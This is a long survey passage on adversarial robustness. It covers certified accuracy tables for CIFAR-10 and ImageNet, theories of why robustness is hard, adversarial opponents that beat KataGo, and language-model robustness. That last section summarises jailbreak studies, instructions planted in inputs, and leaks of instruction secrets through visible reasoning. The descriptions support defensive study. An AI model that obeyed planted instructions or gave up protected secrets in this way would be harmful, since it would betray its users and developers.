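Most of the figures below come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). All the entries are Lipschitz networks, and they differ mainly in how they keep each layer from magnifying changes to its input.

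| Work | Year | Generated training images | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 2021 | no | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| LOT | 2022 | no | 77.1% | 64.3% |
| SLL | 2023 | no | 73.3% | 64.8% |
| LOT, retrained by Altstidl and colleagues | 2023 | yes | 81.42% | 69.05% |
| BRONet | 2025 | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| BRONet | 2025 | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
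| LipNeXt | 2026 | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |

Progress on certified robustness has not stalled. The record for certified accuracy rose by about 12 points in five years without generated training images, and by almost 13 points between May 2023 and January 2026 with them. LipNeXt has also nearly eliminated the usual loss of ordinary accuracy, but its certified accuracy falls quickly as the perturbation budget grows, from 81.7% at 36/255 to 68.6% at twice that distance and 55.8% at three times.

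Researchers who use smoothing usually report results at larger radii. *SPLITZ* (2024) reported 43.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 1.0, compared with an earlier best of 39.8%.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet at L2 36/255

ImageNet photographs contain far more colour values, so the same total budget allows an even smaller change to each one. Hu and colleagues give these results for Lipschitz networks:

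| Work | Year | Generated training images | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 2023 | no | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| LiResNet++ | 2024 | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet | 2025 | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 2025 | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

That is a gain of about six points in three years. The last entry has two billion parameters. A version half the size certified 40.3%, so doubling the network added 0.9 points.

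Smoothing has done considerably better on ImageNet. At an L2 radius of 0.5, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% of images in 2019, and Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified 71% in 2022 by adding a diffusion model. A certificate for 0.5 also covers every smaller change, so smoothing is well ahead at 36/255 too. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports improving further on the best L2 results. Part of the advantage is that smoothing can use pretrained classifiers, such as the one with 88.6% ordinary accuracy in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). But these certificates are probabilistic, and they require running the classifier thousands of times per image.

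### Has the gap between proofs and attack tests narrowed?

The comparison is cleanest on CIFAR-10 at L-infinity 8/255, where both kinds of record exist. The attack-tested figures are RobustBench's "best known" scores.

| Date | Certified accuracy | Best accuracy under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | 32.24% | 59.53% | 27.3 |
| End of 2022 | 40.39% | 66.56% | 26.2 |
| May 2023 | 41.78% | 70.69% | 28.9 |
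| April 2024 to April 2026 | 41.78% | 73.71% | 31.9 |

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack has widened slightly in percentage points. As a proportion of accuracy under attack, certified accuracy has hardly changed, from 54% in 2020 to 57% now. On CIFAR-100 at the same perturbation limit, Altstidl and colleagues certified 17.28% accuracy, while the record under attack is 42.66%.

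For networks trained to be certified, the proofs are almost tight. CROWN-IBP scores 32.64% under AutoAttack and 32.24% by proof, and Melis and colleagues' network scores 36.69% and 35.84%, so better verification could add less than a point to either. The large gap between the best proven and best empirical results exists because the networks that verifiers can handle are much less robust than the best networks they cannot. A breakthrough would require either a more robust verifiable network or a verifier that works on adversarially trained ones.

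For randomized smoothing, the proof itself probably accounts for more of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The standard formula assumes nothing about the underlying classifier, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) attributes part of the gap to this. The gap narrowed when the calculation also used an estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant, but the resulting figures were approximations, not full guarantees.

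### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the changes named in its threat model. BRONet has certificates for 70.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images at an L2 radius of 36/255. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports that the same network's accuracy fell to 21.0% under an L-infinity attack of 8/255. The certificates were still valid, because changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 1.74, twelve times the certified radius.

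An L2 certificate also covers L-infinity changes if its radius is large enough. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity change of 2/255 has an L2 length of at most 0.43, so a certificate with that radius covers it. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) used this conversion to raise the smoothing result at 2/255 from the 62.9% of a 2023 method to 71.8%. That beats the 65.08% from interval training at the same limit, though its guarantee is only probabilistic. At 8/255 the conversion needs a radius of 1.74, which is why smoothing has achieved little there.

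Even within the threat model, a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Benchmark scores include only correct answers, which can be identified because the test images have labels. A deployed system has no labels to check against, and Brau and colleagues point out that a network that is confidently wrong may still have a certificate for its wrong answer.

Certification can also greatly reduce ordinary accuracy. Altstidl and colleagues' certified network, which holds the record at 8/255, classifies 54.75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when nobody attacks it. The best uncertified network classifies 73.71% correctly even under attack, so the certified one makes sense only for someone very worried about attacks that haven't been invented yet.

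The computation needed to certify an image depends on the method. A Lipschitz certificate takes one run of the network. De Palma allowed the verifier up to 600 seconds per image, so the full CIFAR-10 test set could take one machine 69 days. Smoothing needs thousands or tens of thousands of runs per image, so researchers often test it on at most 1,000 images. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024), which uses the diffusion model itself as the classifier, needed between 10⁸ and 10⁹ evaluations per CIFAR-10 image and tested 512 images.

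### Can a later attack undo a proof?

The main reply to these complaints is that certified scores remain valid as attacks improve, which is why Altstidl and colleagues prefer them. CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy of 32.24% dates from 2020, and no attack within the threat model can push its accuracy below that. Certified scores are also easier to use as a measure of progress, because nobody has to correct the early ones for weak testing.

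Smoothing allows a small chance of error. Hu and colleagues put its usual rate of false certificates below 0.1%, which they consider too high for security-critical uses. Every certificate also depends on the program that calculates it.

Software errors can be much more serious. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, who found exploitable flaws in the reference program for GloRo, a well-known type of Lipschitz network. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits as robust within a distance of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

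A common way of estimating L adds to the risk because it approaches the true value from below. A program that stops early gets an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. Gram iteration avoids this error by approaching from above, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) uses it to study certificates under rounded arithmetic. Programmers can fix faults like these without giving up the underlying theorem, but a published certified score is reliable only if the code that computed it is correct.

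## Why did progress slow down?

On CIFAR-10, the record rose only a third as fast after October 2020 as before, and it has not risen at all since April 2024. There are four plausible explanations. The problem may be hard for mathematical reasons, the highest possible score may be well below 100%, robustness may not be worth the trade-offs, or researchers may have used their effort badly and then moved on. The explanation matters for forecasting because a mathematical barrier might also slow progress on other problems with the same structure, whereas a shortage of researchers could end next year.

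### What theorists have proved

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why attackers could fool every known classifier: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers hadn't yet found the right algorithm. Human vision is evidence against the first, because people classify images robustly with few errors. Theorists have proved results about the data and computation needed, but those results depend on simplified models of the data.

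*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) contains the best-known result about data. In its model, each of two classes is a round Gaussian cloud of points in d dimensions, centred at θ or −θ. The centres lie about 1 unit from zero along each axis, while the noise is much larger, of order d^(1/4). One labelled example is still enough to learn a rule that errs at most 1% of the time. The rule multiplies each coordinate of a new point by the same coordinate of the example and adds up the products. The noise largely cancels across many coordinates.

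But the rule's weights are mostly noise, and an attacker can exploit that. Moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight shifts the total by about ε × d × d^(1/4), while the true signal contributes only about d. The attack therefore works once ε exceeds roughly d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, so the number needed to resist the attack is about

n ≈ ε² × √d

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better than this. For an image with 3,072 colour values, √d is about 55.

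The amount of extra data that robustness requires depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second model, where every coordinate is either +1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer value needs no more examples than an ordinary one. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which may be why researchers made faster progress on them. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes later explanations for the gap, some of which again assume Gaussian data.

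There is also direct evidence that CIFAR-10 has too few images. Schmidt and colleagues' network learned to classify its training images correctly even under attack, but scored only 47% on attacked test images. Later teams set records by training on additional photographs or synthetic images, as expected if the dataset was too small.

A shortage of data is probably not the whole problem. Bubeck and colleagues proved that, under broad assumptions about the data, a fairly small number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier if one exists, but finding it may take exponential time. They also constructed a task that a simple linear rule classifies well, but where learning a robust rule takes a number of statistical queries, or averages over the data, that grows exponentially with the dimension. This result applies to a large family of algorithms that learn from such averages, including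 gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network.

The construction hides the robust signal in one or a few random directions within what otherwise looks like Gaussian noise. Photographs may have no such structure, so although the theorem shows that a computational barrier is possible, it doesn't show that CIFAR-10 has one.

### Do robust networks have to be enormous?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied models that fit their training data very closely. Suppose a model has p parameters and fits n examples of dimension d to within less than the noise in their labels. Its Lipschitz constant L, the most by which it can magnify a change, must then be at least of the order

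L ≈ √(n × d ÷ p)

About n parameters are normally enough to fit n examples, but L is then around √d. Bringing L down to about 1 takes n × d parameters. The proof assumes noisy labels and parameters of limited size. It also assumes that the inputs come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Under isoperimetry, any function with a small L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and gets a weaker lower limit on L, √(n ÷ p), so on some data about n parameters may be enough to bring L down to about 1. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later versions of the result, including one that covers common classification losses.

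It is hard to tell whether this limit has held back progress on CIFAR-10, because it depends on what counts as n and d. Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate that the photographs in one CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20. With d = 20 and the 50,000 original training images, the limit requires a million parameters. With all 3,072 colour values and the 50 million synthetic images used for the February 2023 record, it requires about 150 billion. The model that set that record had 267 million parameters, well above the first figure and far below the second.

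Bubeck and Sellke made a similar estimate for ImageNet, though they called it highly speculative. They suggested that a good robust model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

### Does robustness have to reduce accuracy?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which even unlimited data would not help. Each input has one dependable feature, which matches the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and d weak features, each a random number whose average is shifted slightly towards the label.

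Suppose a label is either +1 or −1, and there are 10,000 independent weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of one feature matches the label only 51% of the time, but the sign of their average matches it 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier will use the average. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of that average from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time.

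Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for every possible classifier on such data:

robust accuracy ≤ (p ÷ (1 − p)) × (1 − ordinary accuracy)

Here p is the reliability of the dependable feature. At p = 0.95 the first factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the dependable feature gets 95% on both.

The conflict is built into the example, because the only feature that survives the attack is imperfect. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacker's altered inputs are not proper adversarial examples, because when the surviving feature already points to the wrong class and the attacker flips the others, every feature fits the wrong class. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, because near-identical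 images from different classes are too rare to appear in the benchmark test sets.

The leaderboard results so far support the critics. Between the 2017 and 2024 records on CIFAR-10, accuracy without an attack rose by 6.5 points and robust accuracy rose by almost 30. If there is an unavoidable trade-off between the two, the earlier networks were far from the point where improving one meant lowering the other.

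But photographs do seem to contain something like the feeble features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst change an attacker can make. To isolate the useful but non-robust features, they gave each CIFAR-10 training image a random new label, then altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that label. A picture of a dog might now be labeled "cat", although a person would still see a dog.

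They then trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled pictures. It classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all pictures of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible shapes consistently indicated the wrong answer. The network still scored 43.7%.

So the tiny changes must carry real information about cats, and a network that learns to ignore them gives up that information. This explains why adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy, but it doesn't explain every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit a blind spot in one network without using non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful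 non-robust features are, and whether a network could learn good general representations from them alone.

### Newer explanations from inside the network

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes the weakness to superposition, in which a layer of a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions must overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 others. An attacker who raises all 200 by 0.1 raises the target by 1, though each contributes only 0.005. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the overlap rarely causes problems.

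Gorton and Lewis tested this on tiny networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. When each feature appeared less often, the networks stored more features and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that in another set of toy models, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded once superposition was gone.

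The evidence from ResNet18, a real image network, is weaker. Gorton and Lewis found indirect signs of less superposition in adversarially trained versions of the network, but they had no way to reduce superposition directly and test whether that made it more robust.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this account to non-robust features. Elimadi gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made them drop exactly the weak ones. This is not very surprising, since the strong features were 30 times as large, but it shows how the two accounts could fit together. If both accounts hold for large networks, robustness uses up capacity, so a robust network has to be bigger or represent fewer features.

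Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They generated images that a network confidently assigns to one class and measured how many independent directions those images vary in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10 by the same measure. A set that fills almost the whole space passes close to every image, so a small change is enough to move any image into it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, but the most robust network's set still had about 250 dimensions.

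This is a correlation, and the comparison with people is not exact, because the human figure comes from photographs of, say, cats, rather than every image a person would call a cat, which would include many noisy and distorted ones. In a different comparison, of 144 models on 105 benchmarks, Hoak, Li and McDaniel found only a weak overall correlation between human-like representation and robustness.

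These theories all help explain why robust accuracy is low. They are less useful for explaining why progress slowed when it did, because the mathematics was the same in 2018, when progress was fast, as in 2025, when there was none. The difficulty of the problem can explain the slowdown only if researchers used up the easy improvements first, and the evidence on training compute suggests that they did.

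### How much difference does the ceiling make?

The ceiling is below 100% because some attacks change what a picture shows. Attacks on an ordinary network usually look like faint noise, because the network responds to patterns that people don't notice. A robust network has learned to ignore many of those patterns, so an attacker has to change shapes and shading that people also rely on to recognize things. In a blurry image of 32 by 32 pixels, that can be enough to make an animal unrecognizable or make it look like a different one.

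Bartoldson and colleagues derived their figure of about 90% from a scaling law. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E does not. Better synthetic images lower both B and E. Even with unlimited perfect images, E stays at about 0.5, which corresponds to roughly 90% accuracy under attack.

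In the human test, three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the team's best network. The team judged 727 of them invalid because too few of the four had recognised the labelled object. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Assuming people would have classified all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%, close to the scaling law's prediction.

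That agreement is encouraging, but the human figure doesn't measure how well people resist attacks, because nobody designed the images to fool people. Images made to do so would presumably lower the figure. Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so a large gap remains.

We can estimate the ceiling's effect on the slowdown from the leaderboard figures. The table below compares the pace of progress before and after October 2020 using three measures.

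| Measure of pace | June 2017 to October 2020 | October 2020 to April 2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained per year | 6.5 | 2.2 | 66% |
| Share of the gap to 100% closed per year | 13.8% | 7.2% | 48% |
| Share of the gap to 90% closed per year | 17.6% | 10.6% | 40% |

Measuring progress as a share of the remaining gap makes the slowdown look milder, whatever the target is. On this measure, the slowdown is 48% with a target of 100% and 40% with a target of 90%, so the ceiling accounts for about a sixth of it. The ceiling would matter much more for a network already at 85%.

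### Is robustness too expensive?

In VanillaBench (July 2026), Bunzel measured how much less accurate 186 robust models were, when not under attack, than the best ordinary model on each benchmark. The average gap ranged from 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points.

| Benchmark and attack limit | Robust models | Average loss against the best ordinary model | Average loss against the same or a similar architecture |
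|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much accuracy is lost to robustness itself, because the best ordinary models often have newer designs or far more training data. For about half of the models, though, Bunzel had to use a related architecture as the match. The averages also include early, weak defences. The current CIFAR-10 record-holder scores 93.68% without an attack, less than two points below the 95.34% that Bunzel uses for ordinary networks of a similar design.

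Losing 8.5 points of ordinary accuracy on ImageNet would affect every user of a product, including the great majority who are never attacked, which probably discourages companies from using robust models. But this loss is a poor explanation for the stalled record, because RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy, so a team can top the list despite a large loss of ordinary accuracy.

The amount of computing required is a better explanation. Bartoldson and colleagues' record-setting network took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. They estimate that matching human performance with the same methods would take about 10³⁰, roughly a billion times as many. That would take 25,000 leading AI chips about 3,000 years. They conclude that real progress needs more efficient training methods and better architectures.

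*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* also reports diminishing returns, though for milder changes such as image corruptions and shifts in style. Ten times as much data lowered the attack success rate by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large lowered it by about 13.4%.

### Did researchers waste their effort or leave?

In the 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini says difficulty can't be the only reason for slow progress, and compares robustness with image generation and cryptography. Between 2014 and 2022, image generators went from crude pictures to a convincing corgi on a bicycle in Times Square. Cryptographers took less than six years to arrive at AES, a cipher Carlini calls "basically perfect". Yet robustness researchers, Carlini says, "can't stop publishing defenses that are broken by undergrads".

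The comparison with ciphers is a little unfair, because cryptographers can choose whatever structure makes a cipher secure, while an image classifier has to reproduce human categories that nobody can write down. But the complaint about wasted work is well founded, since many published defences failed when other researchers attacked them properly. Publication incentives also don't encourage researchers to break their own defences.

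Weak testing is an unlikely cause of the later slowdown. Testing was weakest before 2020, when the genuine record for robust accuracy was rising fastest. AutoAttack then made bad defences easier to spot, which should have sped up progress.

Inefficient use of computing did hold back the record a little. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the February 2023 record-holder was too large for the amount of data it trained on. With the same amount of computing, a network less than a third of the size scored 71.59%, about one point above the record-holder's 70.69%.

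The number of researchers working on the problem may have mattered more. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard has 17 entries dated 2022, 4 dated 2023 and none dated after 2024, though entries are only a rough guide to effort. The drop in 2023 came just after the release of ChatGPT, when language models gave robustness researchers new and more urgent problems. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that researchers moved to those problems. They may also have left because they could see that progress on images had become slow and expensive.

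More entries didn't reliably produce more progress. The 40 entries dated 2021 and 2022 raised the overall record by 0.7 points, while the 14 dated 2023 and 2024 raised it by 7.2. Those later gains relied heavily on synthetic images from better generators, which other researchers had built for other purposes. The record for models trained without extra real photographs rose by more than seven points in early 2021, but that gain also came from synthetic images.

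Carlini said the result that had surprised him most was in certified robustness on ImageNet, where one diffusion model outdid six years of work on training robust networks. The pace of progress on robustness has depended partly on inventions from outside the field, so the number of robustness researchers alone can't explain it.

### How much does each explanation account for?

The largest factor in the slowdown between 2020 and 2024 was probably that each improvement took more resources than the last. Early progress benefited from extra photographs and larger networks, but later teams needed tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images to go further. This combines the first and third explanations, since the difficulty of the problem is what makes each gain require more resources. The ceiling accounts for a smaller part of the slowdown, perhaps a sixth. Lost ordinary accuracy and weak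 testing are serious problems, but they explain little of the change in pace.

Part of the slowdown also comes from counting models trained on extra real photographs. Without those models, there is no slowdown until April 2024.

The scaling law doesn't explain why progress has since stopped at 74%, because it predicts slow gains from more computing and the ceiling is still about 16 points away. The most likely reason is a lack of serious attempts, but nobody has shown this directly. A team could test it by repeating the 2024 approach with newer image generators and a larger budget. The necessary computing is readily available. By Bartoldson and colleagues' method of estimation, training Llama 7B, a small language model from 2023, took about 4 × 10²² operations, tens of times more than the CIFAR-10 record.

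The deeper theories are harder to test. Nobody knows whether photographs resemble the data assumed in the hardness theorems closely enough for those limits to apply. Testing the superposition account would require reducing superposition in a full-sized network without adversarial training, then measuring the network's robustness. If robustness improved, researchers would have a new way to make progress, and the slow pace of the past decade would be a worse guide to the next one.

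## Did larger models and language models make the problem easier?

The evidence so far mostly suggests that capability by itself brings little robustness, though deliberate work on safeguards has made the best language models much harder to misuse. It was reasonable to hope that more capable systems would be more robust. The classifiers that set the CIFAR-10 records are small by current standards, and people rarely misread a photograph because of faint noise, so a machine as competent as a person might not either.

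### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Go is a favourable test of the idea because the best programs play far better than any person and learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Training them took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponents won over 97% of their games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet they lost to human amateurs.

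Human experts could exploit the same weakness by hand, in KataGo and in several other programs. But novices can easily learn to defend against it, which made a fix look feasible. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

KataGo's developer had already introduced one of these defences. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games, eventually a few tenths of a percent, started from positions based on the attack. For another defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternately training an opponent to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that opponent. KataGo's developer suspected that the weakness arose because its convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. The team therefore also trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

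They then trained new opponents against each defended program. In the table, "visits" measure how much a program searches before each move, and more visits make it stronger. KataGo is superhuman at about 64 visits, while the transformer program needed about 32,768 to match top human players.

| Defence | Visits per move | Attacking opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (KataGo, 2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
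| Practice positions (KataGo, December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions (KataGo, December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Some of these opponents took far less computation to train than the programs they beat. The one that won 91% of its games took 6% as much, and the one that won 81% took less than 5%, but the one that won 42% took 26%.

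Both kinds of adversarial training helped. After training on the practice positions, KataGo never lost to the original opponent, and after nine rounds of the other kind of training, it lost only a few percent of games to the opponents it had trained against. More search also helped. The opponent that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. But protection against known attacks carried over poorly to new ones, even though most of the new ones were variations on the old.

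Nine rounds may have been too few. In that experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many attacks KataGo could train against. Tseng and colleagues think training on a much larger collection of attacks might work. The improvement would still come from extra work on robustness, since KataGo was already superhuman at Go when it had the weakness.

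### Does robustness grow with model size?

Language models allow a more systematic test because developers release the same design in many sizes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked models from two families, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam.

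Without adversarial training, larger models were harder to attack on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to attack. On a task of comparing word lengths, size made no difference.

Adversarial training was more dependable. Five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. They were also more robust to an attack that differed somewhat from the one used in training, although no model was robust to a very different one.

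Howe and colleagues then asked who gains when both sides spend more. Let D be the computation that the defender spends on adversarial training, and A the computation that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. For a model of fixed size, their results roughly follow

A ∝ D^s, with s less than 1

If s were 0.5, doubling D would raise the compute an attacker needs by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would gain an advantage. The attacker had this advantage at every model size tested. But larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour, and if that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending. The trend comes from classifiers much smaller than today's leading language models, so it is weak evidence about them.

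Later figures for commercial models also suggest that capability matters little. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared commercial models' benchmark scores with their resistance to jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to give help its developer has tried to block. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvements in safeguards to investment in engineering.

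Scale has helped image classifiers when combined with adversarial training. AdvXL, a 2024 model, had about a billion parameters and trained on about 5 billion examples. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reached 71% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255. That is almost nine points above the leaderboard's best score, so the leaderboard understates progress on ImageNet.

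### More computation for each answer

In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI studied a different kind of scaling in two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while an attacker who controlled part of the text tried to make it answer "42". In many such tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned more.

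This result was encouraging because the models had no adversarial training for these tasks. Longer reasoning also tends to improve ordinary answers, whereas adversarially trained image classifiers usually lose some accuracy on ordinary images.

Extra reasoning didn't work reliably against requests for help with harmful acts. The arithmetic task has one right answer, but a policy against harmful help is unclear in borderline cases. Extra reasoning can help a model apply such a policy but doesn't make it more precise, and attackers could often find wording that didn't clearly break it.

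Six months later, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in twelve open models. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, they varied the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). With the higher limit, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of the instructions planted in its input, up from 35%. It also protected a secret in its own instructions about 80% of the time, up from 60%. The models' responses to harmful requests barely changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every limit.

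The benefit also depends on keeping the reasoning hidden. If an attacker can read it, each extra token is another chance for something forbidden to appear. With a chance of at least p at each of L tokens, the chance that it appears somewhere is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in 10,000, that comes to 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues scored only the reasoning of R1-Qwen-14B, the model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. This matters a great deal if the forbidden text is a secret, but less if the attacker wants the model to act on a planted instruction, because the final answer may still be safe.

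*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, for instance from adversarial training. Longer reasoning is therefore a useful supplement to older methods but probably a poor replacement for them.

### Why language models may be the harder case

The standard CIFAR-10 test defines exactly what the attacker may do and what counts as failure. Language models have no such definitions, according to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Developers want a model never to give harmful help, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and even people struggle to judge whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. The attacker also has no natural limit, since any text could be an attack and anyone can retrain a model whose parameters are public.

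One of their examples is unlearning, which originally meant removing the influence of a single training example. Researchers have exact methods for that. With language models, it usually means removing knowledge of a whole topic, such as biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology, and nobody can precisely separate the two.

The lack of a definition also makes defences harder to build. Adversarial training needs a strong attack to train against, and for images, gradients can be used to find one automatically. Gradients are much less useful for text, because it is made of separate words and can't change by tiny amounts. In early 2025, human experts still found better attacks than automated searches did. Defences can't be certified either, because a proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do and what counts as failure.

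Testing has its own problems. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence that blocks every answer the judge would flag gets a perfect score, however many harmful answers the judge misses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so two teams may unknowingly test different systems under the same name.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They point out that some robustness benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure. Some developers never trained their models to refuse requests for it, so a low score may reflect a design choice rather than a weakness under attack.

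They also describe the loss of a useful check. An attacker with no limits can always fool an image classifier by swapping in a different picture, so if a defence appears to survive even that, the test must be faulty. Automated attacks on language models can fail even when the attacker has no limits, so researchers can't easily tell whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing one kind of harm at a time, on open models, with shared leaderboards. This would bring back much of what made CIFAR-10 useful, but also its main drawback, that a good score on a narrow test may mean little in practice.

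Rando and colleagues consider the objection to their own argument that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. This is a fair point, so the lack of a clean score doesn't prove the field has gone backwards. They also consider the objection that newer models are harder to attack, and reply that developers have made progress against typical attacks but have "barely improved" worst-case security.

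Rando and colleagues were blunter in the version for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, which they retitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They had warned in the 2025 abstract that another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress", and they now write that it "may be failing" to do so.

Adversarial training and longer reasoning both produce gains that other teams can measure, so "not any progress" is too strong. But as a scientific problem, language model robustness is in worse shape than image classifier robustness. Researchers have no agreed threat model and no useful guarantees, and outsiders often can't repeat a test on the same system.

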